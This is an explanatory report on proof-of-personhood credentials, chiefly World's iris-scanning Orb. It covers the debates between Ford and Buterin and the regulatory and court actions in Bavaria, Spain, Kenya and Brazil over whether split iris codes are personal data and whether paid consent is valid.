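These systems were tiny when Siddarth and colleagues counted them in 2020. BrightID had 556 users with a passing score. Duniter, a network based in France that requires vouches from five existing members, had 2,801 people holding its currency. Proof of Humanity was still a proposal. Humanity DAO, whose members voted on applicants' social media profiles, had reached about 640 members before it closed that January. Its creators had given up most of their power to change the rules, so they could do little when an attack made joining prohibitively expensive.

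### Ford's four tests

Ford judges each method by four tests. Inclusion means any real person can take part, whatever their nationality, wealth or connections. Equality means each person gets one vote. Security covers protection against theft and fake people, and privacy includes freedom from bribery and coercion.

| Method | Inclusion | Equality | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government identity | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
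| Biometrics | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful | Fails |
| Social trust networks | Fails | Doubtful | Fails | Fails |
| A set number of vouches or checks, as in BrightID | Doubtful | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Pseudonym parties | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The perfect score for pseudonym parties should be discounted somewhat because Ford helped invent them, concedes that the ratings are subjective, and rates what each method could achieve if well designed. The parties may also be less inclusive than the score suggests, since people at work, such as a nurse on shift, can't attend. Biometrics fail on privacy because checking uniqueness requires a searchable database of everyone's biometric data. World has since split its database among several operators, which partly answers that objection.

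Buterin disagrees about social networks, rating their security against fake people as high "if done well". But Ford has a more basic objection that better software wouldn't remove. Maria's friends can confirm that she plays the piano because they have heard her, but they can't confirm that she has no second account, because she wouldn't tell them about it. Asking them to try would also turn friends into informers, and Ford regards having a separate persona as a basic part of privacy.

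### Why a perfect credential could still do harm

Buterin supports proof of personhood but opposes a strict limit of one identity per person. His argument in *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) starts by assuming that the cryptography works perfectly and that the user keeps her secret safe.

Sites would still choose how many accounts to allow per credential, and Buterin expects most to allow only one because it suits their business. Today an ordinary person can open about five Google accounts. People who want to write under a pseudonym, for instance about an illness, usually need a second account. Maria would lose that option even though no site learned her name. She would also have less room for mistakes, because 33 bits of information are enough to single out one person in the world (2³³ is about 8.6 billion), and her writing style and posting hours supply some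 of them.

Buterin's weakest claim is his prediction that sites will limit each person to one account. Under Ford's scheme, a person can have any number of accounts, but their votes count only once. Nullifiers can do the same if the site ties the code to each vote instead of to the account. So the credential doesn't force anyone to give up a pseudonym. Buterin's pessimism is still reasonable because large platforms such as Meta already treat second accounts as a problem.

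The argument from coercion is stronger because it doesn't depend on what sites choose. Maria's secret reveals her nullifier at every site, and a government or an employer could demand it. Buterin notes that the United States has begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public. Today Maria could hide one of hers. A fixed allowance of five accounts wouldn't help much, because anyone demanding them would know to ask for all five.

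The phone and the site could compute the code together, so Maria couldn't reveal it without the site's help. That makes coercion harder, but the site has to stay in operation. Biometric systems face a further danger. Buterin warned in 2023 that a government could scan everyone at the border and register their eyes under keys that it controls.

Finally, if a site accepts only one credential, an error by its issuer shuts a person out completely, while a site that accepts several gives them another chance. Hiding names doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't help someone who can't get a credential because their eyes are damaged or they have no passport.

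Civil liberties groups have mostly objected to identification in general. The Internet Society's *Digital Identity* (2017) criticised a trend towards "insisting that there should be no online access without authentication", and warned that this would most burden the next 1.5 billion people to come online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote of "efforts encouraging online companies to implement identity and age verification requirements" in *Verifying Trust in Digital ID Is Still Incomplete* (2025). A credential that hides the holder's name partly answers these objections, but not Buterin's.

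### Forty accounts for the price of 1,600

Even if people need more than one identity, a site still has to stop one person from having thousands. It could charge for each account, but some people can't pay, and a rich attacker could buy influence by paying for many accounts. Buterin's example is Twitter's $8 monthly fee for a verified badge, which was too low to prevent much abuse.

Buterin proposes that N identities should cost N². He reasons that someone with ten times the resources can buy ten times the votes and also has ten times as much at stake in the result, so the votes are worth 100 times as much to them and should be priced to match. The Nth identity therefore costs N² − (N − 1)², or 2N − 1, which makes the first cost one unit, the second three and the fortieth 79. An attacker with forty accounts pays 1,600 units instead of 40, while Maria pays only three for a second account.

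To charge these prices, however, a system must detect that the forty accounts belong to the same person. A one-per-person credential with a hidden counter could do this, but anyone who obtained the secret could find all forty accounts.

Buterin settles for pluralistic identity, in which many issuers exist and none dominates. Most people can easily get an email account and a phone number. A passport takes more effort, and a second passport is out of reach for most. Each extra identity is harder to get than the last, and nobody can be sure how many a given person has. That uncertainty protects people, but it would disappear if one credential became nearly universal. World, with 18 million users, is nowhere near that, but the European wallet could come closer within the EU.

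Ford and Buterin disagree about the budget vote. Accepting several kinds of credential would let Maria vote more times than a neighbour who has only one. Buterin admitted in 2023 that social networks would let wealthy and well-connected people collect more identities. Extra identities matter little for comments, but they could decide a close vote. Siddarth and colleagues note that a democracy can tolerate a limited number of fake members, though it would have to know roughly how many it had.

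### Several issuers and other ways in

Adler and colleagues also worry about concentrated power, which is partly why they favour several issuers. This is close to pluralistic identity, although if the list of issuers is short and well known, a coercer would still know which credentials to ask for. They also call for voluntary use and other ways for people without a credential to use a site.

The promise of voluntary use is weaker because sites could make the credential compulsory in practice, as the critic on rud.is expects them to do with PACT's tokens. Issuers can't stop sites from doing this, but a law could.

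It is also unclear whether people want several issuers. Ide and Sharma interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, in October 2024. The participants watched a video about personhood credentials and discussed six uses, including banking, social media and AI chatbots. They then sketched their own designs and answered a short survey.

Most participants trusted governments to issue the credential, and nonprofit organisations came second. Government documents were the most popular evidence for every use except social media and chatbots. For chatbots, participants preferred a phone number, then an iris scan, but the interviewers had used an iris scan as their chatbot example, which may have influenced the answers. One participant rejected government credentials for social media as "another layer of surveillance". Another feared that issuers would "have the power that can be abused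 later".

The group split over the number of issuers. Some wanted one, for simplicity, and others wanted several, so that no single body held all the data. The group was too small to represent the public, and it probably understood the choice better than most people would, because nearly half had a background in computer science.

Several participants also wanted protection against stolen or shared credentials. They suggested repeated face or fingerprint scans, and one proposed a video call in which applicants show the whole room to prove that nobody is controlling them. Such checks might expose some coercion, but they would give issuers much more information about the people they enrol.

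## Is a split iris code still personal data?

World now splits every iris code among several operators, and Tools for Humanity calls the pieces anonymous. If they are, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would not apply to them, because it covers only personal data. World would need no legal basis for keeping the pieces, and Maria could not make anyone delete hers.

From 2 April to 8 May 2024, World offered to delete people's iris codes on request. It then began splitting the codes, and later told the Bavarian regulator that it had no duty to delete the pieces because they were not personal data.

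### Four articles and one iris code

Four articles of the GDPR determine how the law treats an iris code. If a split code isn't personal data under Article 4(1), the other three don't apply.

| Article | Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 4(1) | Does the information relate to a person whom someone has identified or could identify? | It is personal data. The controller needs a legal basis, must inform the person and must often delete the data on request. |
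| 4(14) | Did technical processing derive it from a person's body or behaviour, and does it allow or confirm unique identification? | It is biometric data. |
| 9 | Does the controller use it to identify a person uniquely? | The GDPR forbids the processing unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. |
| 35 | Is the processing likely to put people at high risk? | The controller must write an impact assessment before it starts. |

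Most of the dispute is about the words "could identify". Under the GDPR's preamble, regulators should count every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. The preamble lists "singling out" as one such means. Someone can single Maria out from a crowd without knowing her name.

Suppose Maria has just looked into the Orb, and her whole iris code is still inside it. The code differs from everyone else's, so it singles her out and is personal data. It is also biometric data, because software computed it from pictures of her body and it can be used to confirm that a second picture shows the same person. People disagree about whether Article 9 applies. Tools for Humanity says it isn't identifying anyone, because it wants to know only whether Maria is new, not who she is. Article 35 applies either way if the risk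 is high, and the Spanish regulator's list of high-risk processing includes both biometric data and new technology.

The company accepts that its German subsidiary is the controller of the personal data that the Orb handles in Spain, but it disputes the purpose of the scan and the status of the data afterwards.

### What Bavaria ordered

World's European subsidiary is in Bavaria, so the Bavarian regulator for private companies, BayLDA, leads the case for the whole EU and consults the other regulators. According to its full decision (BayLDA, 2025), it noticed the project in press reports at the end of 2022. It opened an inquiry in April 2023 after the French regulator asked for information, although nobody had complained yet. Its staff inspected the Erlangen offices that September. In December 2023 BayLDA told the company that it was not protecting the iris codes well enough, and the company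 introduced the split system in May 2024.

BayLDA announced on 19 December 2024 that it had reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation, the controller at the time, for keeping iris codes as readable text in a database until 14 May 2024. The foundation also had to delete the codes and pieces it had collected through its European business since the July 2023 launch, and to set up a way for people to have their data erased.

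World already asked Maria to consent to the first comparison, on the day she enrolled. It relied on its "legitimate interests" to keep her code and compare it with the codes of everyone who enrolled later. This legal basis lets a controller go ahead without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's. BayLDA ruled that World needs explicit consent for the later comparisons too.

The foundation objected that this would "fatally defeat the purpose" of World ID. People can have their codes deleted by withdrawing consent, so a user banned from the city forum could delete her code, enrol again and return with a new nullifier. The problem is real, and BayLDA's own description of the system mentions it. But World could cancel the old credential when it deletes the code, so nobody would hold two at once, and each new enrolment would require another visit to an Orb. Someone could still vote twice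 on the budget by deleting her code after the first vote and enrolling again before voting closed.

All the deadlines run from the day the decision becomes definitive, so an appeal would delay them. The company said it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). BayLDA's annual report for 2025, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* (2026), has no chapter on the case. That would fit an appeal still pending in March 2026, but it doesn't prove there was one.

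If the foundation ignored every order, it would owe €440,000, far less than investors have paid for World's currency. But BayLDA can demand such payments repeatedly until a company complies, and it has left open the possibility of a separate fine.

### The argument over the whole code

The foundation argued that anyone who stole the iris codes could not tell whose they were. It said a code isn't linked to a name, a World ID or anything else that would identify its owner. It also said that only an Orb takes suitable pictures, which need high resolution and infrared light, and that only World has its version of the algorithm.

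BayLDA replied that an iris code is itself an identifier, so it doesn't have to point to one. Unlike an account balance, which could be anybody's until someone attaches a name to it, an iris code singles out one person by itself. World uses it to decide whether that person gets a World ID and some cryptocurrency. The foundation said that nobody could rebuild an iris from its code, but BayLDA considered this irrelevant because it is enough that the same eye produces a matching code next time.

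The foundation also relied on *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling by the EU Court of Justice on network addresses that change from one connection to the next. The court said that data are not personal if linking them to someone is illegal or practically impossible. BayLDA answered that an iris stays the same, while such an address stops identifying anyone once it changes and so needs a link to other information.

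As a fallback, BayLDA argued that the foundation could match codes to people through good photographs on social media or job sites. This is its weakest argument. BayLDA cites no experiment to support it, and World presumably built an infrared camera because ordinary photographs don't capture the iris well enough. But BayLDA doesn't need this argument if the iris code is itself an identifier.

Other data about Maria remain personal whether or not her split iris code does. BayLDA found that World receives a user's network address every time they use their World ID.

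### Why Bavaria also counted the pieces

BayLDA examined the first version of the split system, which was much weaker than the current one. The Orb sent Maria's whole code to two companies, the German subsidiary of Tools for Humanity and the foundation's subsidiary in Munich. Each company compared the code with the pieces it stored, and they added up their partial results. Both did the heavy computing on Amazon's cloud. Anyone who merged the two databases could rebuild every code. The foundation pointed out that its contracts with the two companies penalised merging the pieces.

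BayLDA found that the pieces of the split iris code were personal data. It said that assessing such a system requires looking at its technical and organisational safeguards and at the corporate ties between the parties. That approach worked against two closely connected companies, but it might favour today's four outside operators, who never see a whole code. BayLDA postponed a detailed review of whether the split system is secure enough, and left for a separate decision whether the original impact assessment met Article 35.

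### Spain steps in

In March 2024 the Spanish regulator, AEPD, acted without waiting for Bavaria. It used Article 66 of the GDPR, which lets a national regulator take emergency measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's regulator leads the case. AEPD's *Acuerdo de adopción de medida provisional* cites complaints that Orb operators in shopping centres scanned minors and that it wasn't clear they were collecting biometric data. One complainant couldn't use the online deletion form because the code it required always arrived too late. AEPD told the company to stop scanning in Spain, block the data it had collected and report back within 72 hours.

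Tools for Humanity sued within days. The foundation's data protection officer accused AEPD of "circumventing established procedures", according to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin fights Spanish regulator’s ban in court*. The National Court ruled on 11 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. It left the ban in place because the public interest in protecting people's data outweighed the company's interest, according to *Worldcoin zobowiązuje się do zaprzestania działalności w Hiszpanii* from UODO, Poland's regulator. On that reasoning, the judges did not need to decide whether an iris code is personal data.

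When the three months ended, the company made a legally binding promise not to operate in Spain, according to AEPD's *Worldcoin commits to stop its activity in Spain* (2024). UODO says the promise would last until the end of 2024 or until Bavaria's final decision. Bavaria issued that decision 12 days before the end of the year.

### The warning before Barcelona

On 23 January 2026 the company's data protection officer emailed AEPD that the company would reopen in Spain in February, at a new site in Barcelona. The officer listed improvements, including Personal Custody, which stores people's images on their own phones, and the current multi-party system, AMPC. The officer wrote that AMPC "anonymizes data once it leaves the Orb", and that the Worldcoin Foundation therefore no longer took part in data processing. The company was still claiming that the pieces were anonymous more than a year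 after Bavaria had rejected that view.

AEPD responded with a formal warning, which PPC Land (2026) dates to 13 February. A regulator can issue one when planned processing might break the GDPR, without proving that it would. AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026) is therefore weaker evidence than the Bavarian decision, and much of it is hedged with "could" or "appears to". But unlike the Bavarian decision, it addresses the current system.

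AEPD compared the Orb's uniqueness check with each part of the definition in Article 4(14). The Orb applies technical processing to images of the iris and produces a code, which the company uses to check that a person is unique and hasn't registered before. AEPD thought this could well be biometric processing. It didn't examine the mathematics of AMPC, and described the code as a biometric pattern that the company stores using various cryptographic techniques.

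The AEPD also doubted that Personal Custody gives people control. When the company says "your device", it seems to mean its own app on the device. Maria can reach her images only through that app, and the company keeps some influence over it.

In its warning, AEPD then questioned whether World needs to compare eyes at all. Under Article 35, a company has to show that its processing is necessary and proportionate. If several methods work equally well, it must choose the least intrusive, so it has to consider an option without biometrics. Local authentication compares Maria with one stored reference, for example when she unlocks her phone with her face. AEPD said that this method, if well designed, can often be more proportionate than identification, which needs much stronger reasons because it affects more people. The company's impact assessments had not settled these points. AEPD also found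 that the company's privacy documents gave no legal basis for the biometric processing, no exception under Article 9 and no explanation of how people could exercise their rights.

But local authentication can't replace the uniqueness check. It shows that the same person has come back to the same phone, and Maria could pass it on two phones with two accounts. Something else, such as a state register, would have to establish uniqueness. A register might work nearly as well for Barcelona residents with identity cards, though not for everyone an Orb can enrol. World can fairly say that it wants to count everyone, but then it has to explain why a Barcelona resident who needs only to prove her personhood to a local forum should be included in a worldwide comparison of iris codes.

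The AEPD has kept to this approach. Its guide on biometric access to buildings, announced on 3 December 2026, distinguishes comparing a person with many others from comparing them with one reference, and requires companies to check whether a less intrusive method would work equally well (AEPD, 2026).

### After the warning

The warning didn't ban the relaunch or impose a fine. On 16 February the AEPD said the company had postponed the relaunch (MLex, *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says*, 2026).

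The company had reason to be careful, because the AEPD fines identity apps. It fined Yoti, a British company, €950,000 over biometric data. Yoti stopped offering its Digital ID app to new users in Spain on 10 September 2026 and has appealed to the National Court (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*).

Other regulators could follow Spain's example. In October 2025 the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works asked Austria's regulator to consider emergency measures against World under Article 66 (*Anregung einer amtswegigen Prüfung von „Worldcoin“*, 2025).

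### A ruling about bank shareholders

Both sides can use the Court of Justice's decision of 4 September 2025 in a case about the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the SRB asked the bank's shareholders and creditors for comments. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Only the SRB could link a code to a person.

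Several people complained that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower court then annulled the EDPS's decision, partly because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but it defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

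The Court of Justice held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone. If the safeguards really prevent a recipient from identifying people, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB had a duty to inform people when it collected their comments, and that duty depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them. Because it could, it should have told them about Deloitte, even if Deloitte had no way to identify them. The court set aside the lower court's judgment.

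### Two readings for World

World can argue that its operators are in a better position than Deloitte was. Deloitte could read the comments, but each operator has only numbers that reveal nothing on their own. The SRB kept a key that linked codes to names, and World says that neither Tools for Humanity nor the foundation holds any pieces. Identifying someone would require separate organisations in several countries to break their commitments and pool their pieces. If this is "practically impossible" in the sense of *Breyer*, the pieces are anonymous to everyone who has them.

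The regulators can reply that the ruling also considered the position of the body that collected the data at the time of collection. Tools for Humanity collects Maria's whole code inside the Orb and decides what happens next. Turning personal data into anonymous data is processing, so the scan, the computation and the splitting need a legal basis even if the result is anonymous. In *IAB Europe*, a 2024 case that BayLDA cites, the Court of Justice held that a body can be a controller without access to the data. So Tools for Humanity would not escape responsibility merely by storing none of the pieces.

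The purposes also differ, because Deloitte had no need to know who had written a comment, while World keeps the pieces to recognise Maria and refuse her if she comes back. Someone who could get a scan of her eye into the system, perhaps through a compromised Orb, would learn that she had enrolled. World can object that an Orb checks for a living eye and that the operators reveal only a yes or a no, but the yes depends on a stored entry about Maria and changes how World treats her.

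World's reading seems stronger for a single operator and the regulators' for the system as a whole, so both can be right. Nethermind might have no GDPR duties for its piece even if Tools for Humanity has them for the entire collection. In that case, Tools for Humanity would need a legal basis for processing Maria's data, and it would have to inform her and give her a way to have her entry deleted.

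World could delete Maria's data without learning her name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that can't tell whose data it holds may refuse deletion requests, unless the person supplies the information needed to find their data. Maria could supply another scan, which the operators could match to the entry they need to remove.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One would amend Article 4(1) so that information is not personal for a body that can't identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use, even if another body could. This would strengthen World's case that the individual operators don't hold personal data. It would help Tools for Humanity less, because the company's own equipment produces the whole code.

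Another amendment would add an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification, meaning a check that someone is who they claim to be. The exception would apply only if the person had sole control of the biometric data or of the means of checking them. This is close to the local authentication that AEPD prefers. The exception could cover the face check in World's app, which AEPD understands to run on the user's phone, if the company could overcome AEPD's doubts about who controls the app. It would not cover the uniqueness check, which compares Maria with millions of people and uses data that other organisations hold.

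Neither change was law in March 2026, when BayLDA presented an annual report that still described the package as a set of proposals. Both need the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

### What would settle it

A court judgment on the Bavarian order would help most to settle the question, especially if the German judges asked the Court of Justice whether split codes are personal data for the company that designed the system. But the order concerns the version with two related companies, so World could lose that case and still argue that the current system is different.

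Beyond the mathematics, a regulator ruling on the current system would have to find out how many operators must pool their pieces to rebuild a code, and what contracts and local laws would do to stop them. It would also need to know who can submit a code for comparison, and whether Tools for Humanity can replace an operator or change its software without the others' consent. If the company can do either, the operators' independence gives Maria little protection from it, and World's claim of anonymity is hard to defend.

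## Is consent valid when people are paid to be scanned?

World relies on people's consent to scan them, but it has attracted many of them to the Orb with free WLD. If the payment makes their consent invalid, the scans were unlawful from the start, however well World protected the iris codes afterwards.

A Kenyan court took up this question in May 2025. Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 requires consent to be free, specific, informed and unequivocal, much as the GDPR does, so the arguments in the case could also apply in Europe.

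### A year of warnings before the launch

World began collecting scans in Kenya in 2021 as a test. Kenya's privacy regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), learned of the scanning only in 2022, when the news site BuzzFeed approached the office for a story, according to *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities in the Country* (Mureithi, 2024).

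The correspondence that followed appears in the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025). Tools for Humanity sent the ODPC an impact assessment in June 2022. The ODPC doubted that the processing was legal, and on 23 June it told the company to restrict its use of Kenyans' data. The company said it had stopped the scans but refused to block its app. On 14 September its lawyers wrote that it would go ahead with processing sensitive data. The next day the ODPC registered the company's German subsidiary as a data controller.

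The judge later called the lawyers' email "utter defiance". The ODPC's letter had restricted the company until 60 days had passed or it had shown a lawful basis, "whichever is later", as quoted in an earlier ruling, the High Court of Kenya's *Office of the Data Protection Commissioner v Tools for Humanity Corporation (Worldcoin)* (2024). The 60 days ended on 22 August, but the company had not satisfied the ODPC about its legal basis, so the restriction still applied. The judge's own summary of the restriction left out "whichever is later".

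In May 2023 the ODPC told both the American and the German company to stop collecting sensitive data, but World launched publicly in Kenya that July. It offered 25 WLD, worth about 7,000 shillings or $50, to anyone who let an Orb scan them. Thousands went to a conference centre in Nairobi for the tokens, according to Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin's Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion*.

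The government suspended the project on 2 August. In a joint statement, the ODPC and the telecoms regulator said that paying for consent "borders on inducement", according to the Communications Authority of Kenya's *CA and Data Commissioner Warn Kenyans Over Worldcoin*. Nation's *MPs censure CS Eliud Owalo over misleading report on Worldcoin* reports that the company's chief executive, Alex Blania, told members of parliament that about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by then. If each of them had received the full 25 tokens at the July price, World would have given away tokens worth about $17.5 million.

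### What the regulator and Parliament found

The ODPC cancelled both companies' registrations on 5 September 2023 and published its findings the next day. It found that people's consent was invalid and that sending their data abroad was unlawful. It also suspended the company's operations for 12 months or until it complied, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Mureithi writes that a parliamentary committee, reporting the same month, found breaches of Kenya's data protection, consumer protection and computer misuse laws. The committee also criticised the law itself for giving the ODPC no good way to vet foreign companies. The commissioner told the committee that her office could investigate but not arrest anyone, and that it had asked for its own "data police".

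Blania told the committee that the project "does not and never will involve the collection or selling of data", allAfrica reported. The claim about collection is hard to accept, because the company's chief legal officer wrote on 1 September 2023 that the Worldcoin Foundation held Kenyans' iris codes in the United States, and their face and iris images in Italy or South Africa.

In June 2024, after Kenya's chief prosecutor closed his case, the company announced it would return. Two other cases were already before the High Court.

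### Who took World to court

The ODPC and a group of civil society organisations each brought a case, so reports differ on who sued. The ODPC went to court in August 2023 to secure the data while it investigated, and a judge froze the data that month. In January 2024 Justice Kanyi Kimondo ordered the companies to preserve everything they had collected in Kenya since April 2022. He also blamed the ODPC for registering them without proper checks, and called the later cancellation "a poor stratagem to cover-up the negligence".

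Justice Roselyne Aburili gave the judgment on 5 May 2025 in a case brought by five organisations: the Katiba Institute, the Law Society of Kenya, the Kenya Human Rights Commission, the International Commission of Jurists and the African Center for Open Governance. The ODPC was formally one of the parties they sued, but it sided with them on most points.

The companies argued that the organisations should have complained to the ODPC first. Aburili disagreed, because under the Act only a person whose own data is at issue can make that kind of complaint.

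### What Justice Aburili decided

Section 31 of the Act, like Article 35 of the GDPR, requires an impact assessment. The company pointed to the one it had sent in June 2022 and updated in September 2023, after the suspension. The ODPC had objected that this assessment left the contracts between the companies unclear and didn't justify the legal bases they relied on. Aburili found that the companies had failed to carry out the required assessment, although she did not discuss the document's contents. Her orders cover inadequate assessments as well as missing ones, so filing an assessment is not enough if it is inadequate.

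She also found that the companies had collected data without first registering, which section 18 requires. This was clearly true of the early tests. By the July 2023 launch, both Tools for Humanity companies had certificates, but the Worldcoin Foundation, its sister company World Assets and a local agent, Platinum De Plus, did not. The foundation's failure to register was the most serious because it held the iris codes. Aburili declined to cancel the certificates only because the ODPC had already cancelled them.

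She held that people's consent was not free, specific or informed. The tokens were one reason. Another was that agents had installed the app and accepted the terms on people's behalf. A single consent form also covered several purposes, including the uniqueness check, improving algorithms, training AI models on iris images and training staff, so nobody could agree to the check and refuse the rest.

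Two further findings did not depend on consent. The companies had shown no evidence that they met the conditions for sending data abroad, and they had used the Orb without the approval that Kenya requires for communications equipment.

Aburili made three orders:

- The companies may not collect or process Kenyans' biometric data with an Orb if they lack an adequate impact assessment or obtain consent by offering cryptocurrency. The foundation, World Assets and Platinum De Plus must also register first.
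- The court quashed the decision to collect the data.
- The companies had to destroy the data within seven days, under the ODPC's supervision.

The ODPC confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026). Kagonye's *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (2026) quotes the notice as covering "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". The company appears to have complied instead of appealing.

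Deletion also creates the loophole the foundation warned about in Bavaria. Unless World cancelled the old credentials, some of these Kenyans could enrol again in another country and get a second one.

### Was the payment enough by itself?

Under the judgment, the ban applies if the companies either lack an adequate impact assessment or pay for consent in cryptocurrency. World therefore can't resume paying for consent in tokens just by completing an adequate assessment.

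The judgment's reasoning about payment is weaker. Aburili wrote that the tokens raised questions about consent, that people may have felt pressure and that the offer could be seen as irresistible. She concluded from these possibilities that people had not consented freely, but cited no survey or testimony showing how many would have refused without the money. She didn't need that evidence to rule against the companies, because someone whose agent taps "accept" for them has not consented, paid or not. A court in another country could adopt the rest of the judgment and still allow a modest reward for people who understood what they were agreeing to.

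The evidence that people were badly informed is stronger. Amnesty International Kenya (2023) found that most people in the queues had no adequate opportunity to learn the terms, and that notices in many places read "Come get your share." The staff may not have understood the terms either, in which case they could not have explained them. A manager at Sense Marketing, which recruited agents to sign people up in malls, told the court he had understood that the Orb stored nothing and that all scans were deleted, but the foundation was keeping people's iris codes.

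### The case for letting people sell a scan

The Kenyan lawyer Gabriel Mwangi agrees with much of the ODPC's decision but objects to its treatment of payment. The ODPC relied on section 32(4) of the Act, which closely resembles a GDPR rule. Under that section, regulators must consider whether a company made a contract or service conditional on consent to processing that the contract doesn't need. The ODPC said the company had used its economic influence by giving tokens only to people who agreed to a scan.

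Mwangi's *Does section 32 (4) of the Data Protection Act Outlaw Trading in Biometric Data?* illustrates what the rule forbids with a navigation app that demands fingerprints, which it doesn't need to give directions. World's offer was different because it was paying for the scan itself. On this view, the ODPC had outlawed trade in personal data without any instruction from Parliament. The Act seems to expect some trade, since it provides for guidelines on the commercial use of personal data. The five organisations asked Aburili to order the government to issue those guidelines. She declined because the ODPC had shown that it was working on the matter.

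Mwangi is probably right about the main purpose of section 32(4), but that doesn't make World's enrolments valid. The section lists its test "among others", so a regulator may also consider economic pressure. The form would fail even on Mwangi's reading, because World needed a uniqueness check to give each person one grant but didn't need to train AI models on their irises.

Payment is also hard to reconcile with the right to withdraw consent. Under the Act, anyone can withdraw at any time, although this doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Suppose Maria lived in Nairobi, took the tokens, sold them and asked World to delete her code the next day. If World could demand the money back, she would lose money by withdrawing, and under Kenya's regulations consent isn't freely given if withdrawing it brings a detriment. If World couldn't, it would have paid for permission that she could cancel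 at once. So a company can pay for a scan, but it can't buy lasting rights to the result.

### When a reward becomes undue pressure

An offer of money normally gives people an extra choice. If Maria refuses the tokens, she is no worse off than before World arrived. The five organisations argued that losing the reward would be a detriment to her, but the same is true of any reward, including supermarket loyalty points. Under that rule, consent would be invalid whenever a company offered anything in return.

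A narrower objection is that a large, immediate reward draws attention away from a distant risk. Maria can spend 7,000 shillings this week, while a leaked iris code could cause trouble in 20 years, and she can't change her eyes. The problem is worse when the reward is larger, when the choice is harder to undo, and when tokens are handed out to a crowd on the spot. A clear explanation and a few days to decide would reduce it.

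Paying people in a new currency also makes the offer harder to judge. In 2023 the companies told the court that the price of WLD fluctuated and put it at 180 shillings. At that price the 25 tokens were worth 4,500 shillings, not 7,000.

Poverty makes the pressure stronger, because 7,000 shillings matters more to someone who can't pay the rent. Aburili wrote of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". But if poverty alone made consent invalid, poor people couldn't accept a payment that richer people could, which would be an odd way to protect them. Having Orb operators ask about people's income also seems unworkable. A regulator could instead consider how the reward compares with ordinary local earnings and whether the company aimed it at people in need. World could then offer a small payment for the time a visit takes, but not a sum that many people in the area would find very hard to refuse.

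### Discounts, and services that require the credential

Suppose a ticket shop gave Maria 10% off for having a World ID. Aburili's order mentions only cryptocurrency, but her reasoning would apply to anything valuable enough to sway people, which a small discount is less likely to be. The shop would also have a stronger case if the benefit depended on counting people, such as one cheap ticket per person, because the uniqueness check would then serve a purpose that Maria had asked for. It would still have to explain why an identity card couldn't do the same job.

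A requirement can put more pressure on people than a reward. If Maria's employer, bank or dating app accepted only a World ID, refusing would deprive her of something she already had or needed. World's plan to put Orbs in client offices raises this problem, because employees may not feel able to refuse a device their employer has installed.

Sites can also start requiring the credential after people enrol. Maria might have been scanned for fun, years before her bank began asking for it. She could then lose her bank account by deleting her code, so her right to withdraw would mean much less than it did when she agreed. World could reduce the problem by contractually requiring sites to accept another proof as well.

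### Payment rulings in other countries

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, addressed payment more directly than the Kenyan court. In January 2025 it ordered Tools for Humanity to stop offering cryptocurrency or any other compensation for iris scans, and in February it rejected the company's appeal. The ANPD reasoned that payment could interfere with a free decision, especially when people were vulnerable. World could still scan unpaid volunteers, so the Brazilian case isolates the question of payment better than the Kenyan one, where the scans were unlawful for several other reasons.

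When the privacy commission in the Philippines ordered the company to stop processing data there in October 2025, it too considered that the offer of money had undermined people's consent.

Not every suspension is about payment. Indonesia suspended the project in May 2025, around the time of the Kenyan judgment, because of how its local operators had registered. Counting every suspension as a ruling against paid consent would make the question seem more settled than it is.

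### What a lawful enrolment would look like

Suppose World wanted to return to Nairobi. On the Kenyan rulings, it would need to take these steps:

1. Every company that decides how to use the scans, or handles them for another company, registers with the ODPC. This includes the foundation and local agents. Both Tools for Humanity companies need new certificates, because the ODPC cancelled the old ones.
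2. World completes an impact assessment that covers the current system and waits until the ODPC's objections are resolved. It obtains approval for the Orb, and either keeps the data in Kenya or shows that it meets the conditions for sending them abroad.
3. Maria reads the terms on her own phone, in a language she knows well, and nobody taps the screen for her. The operator can tell her what World keeps, where and for how long.
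4. She decides separately about the uniqueness check, storage of her images and AI training. Refusing the last two doesn't affect her World ID.
5. She receives no tokens for the scan.
6. She can withdraw later without paying anything back. World deletes her code and cancels the credential.

Step 5 would be the hardest for World. It could instead offer the same tokens to anyone who proved they were one person in another way, such as with an identity card. Maria could then get the tokens without a scan, so they would no longer be a reason to agree to one. No court has ruled on such an arrangement, and in Brazil the ANPD might still treat the tokens as payment for the iris scan.

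## What Illinois law would demand of a scan

In Bavaria and Brazil, regulators acted for the people World had scanned, and in Kenya five organisations went to court for them. In Illinois, Maria could sue by herself, because the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) lets anyone aggrieved by a violation claim at least $1,000. Its rules are specific enough that a lawyer can check a sign-up form against them.

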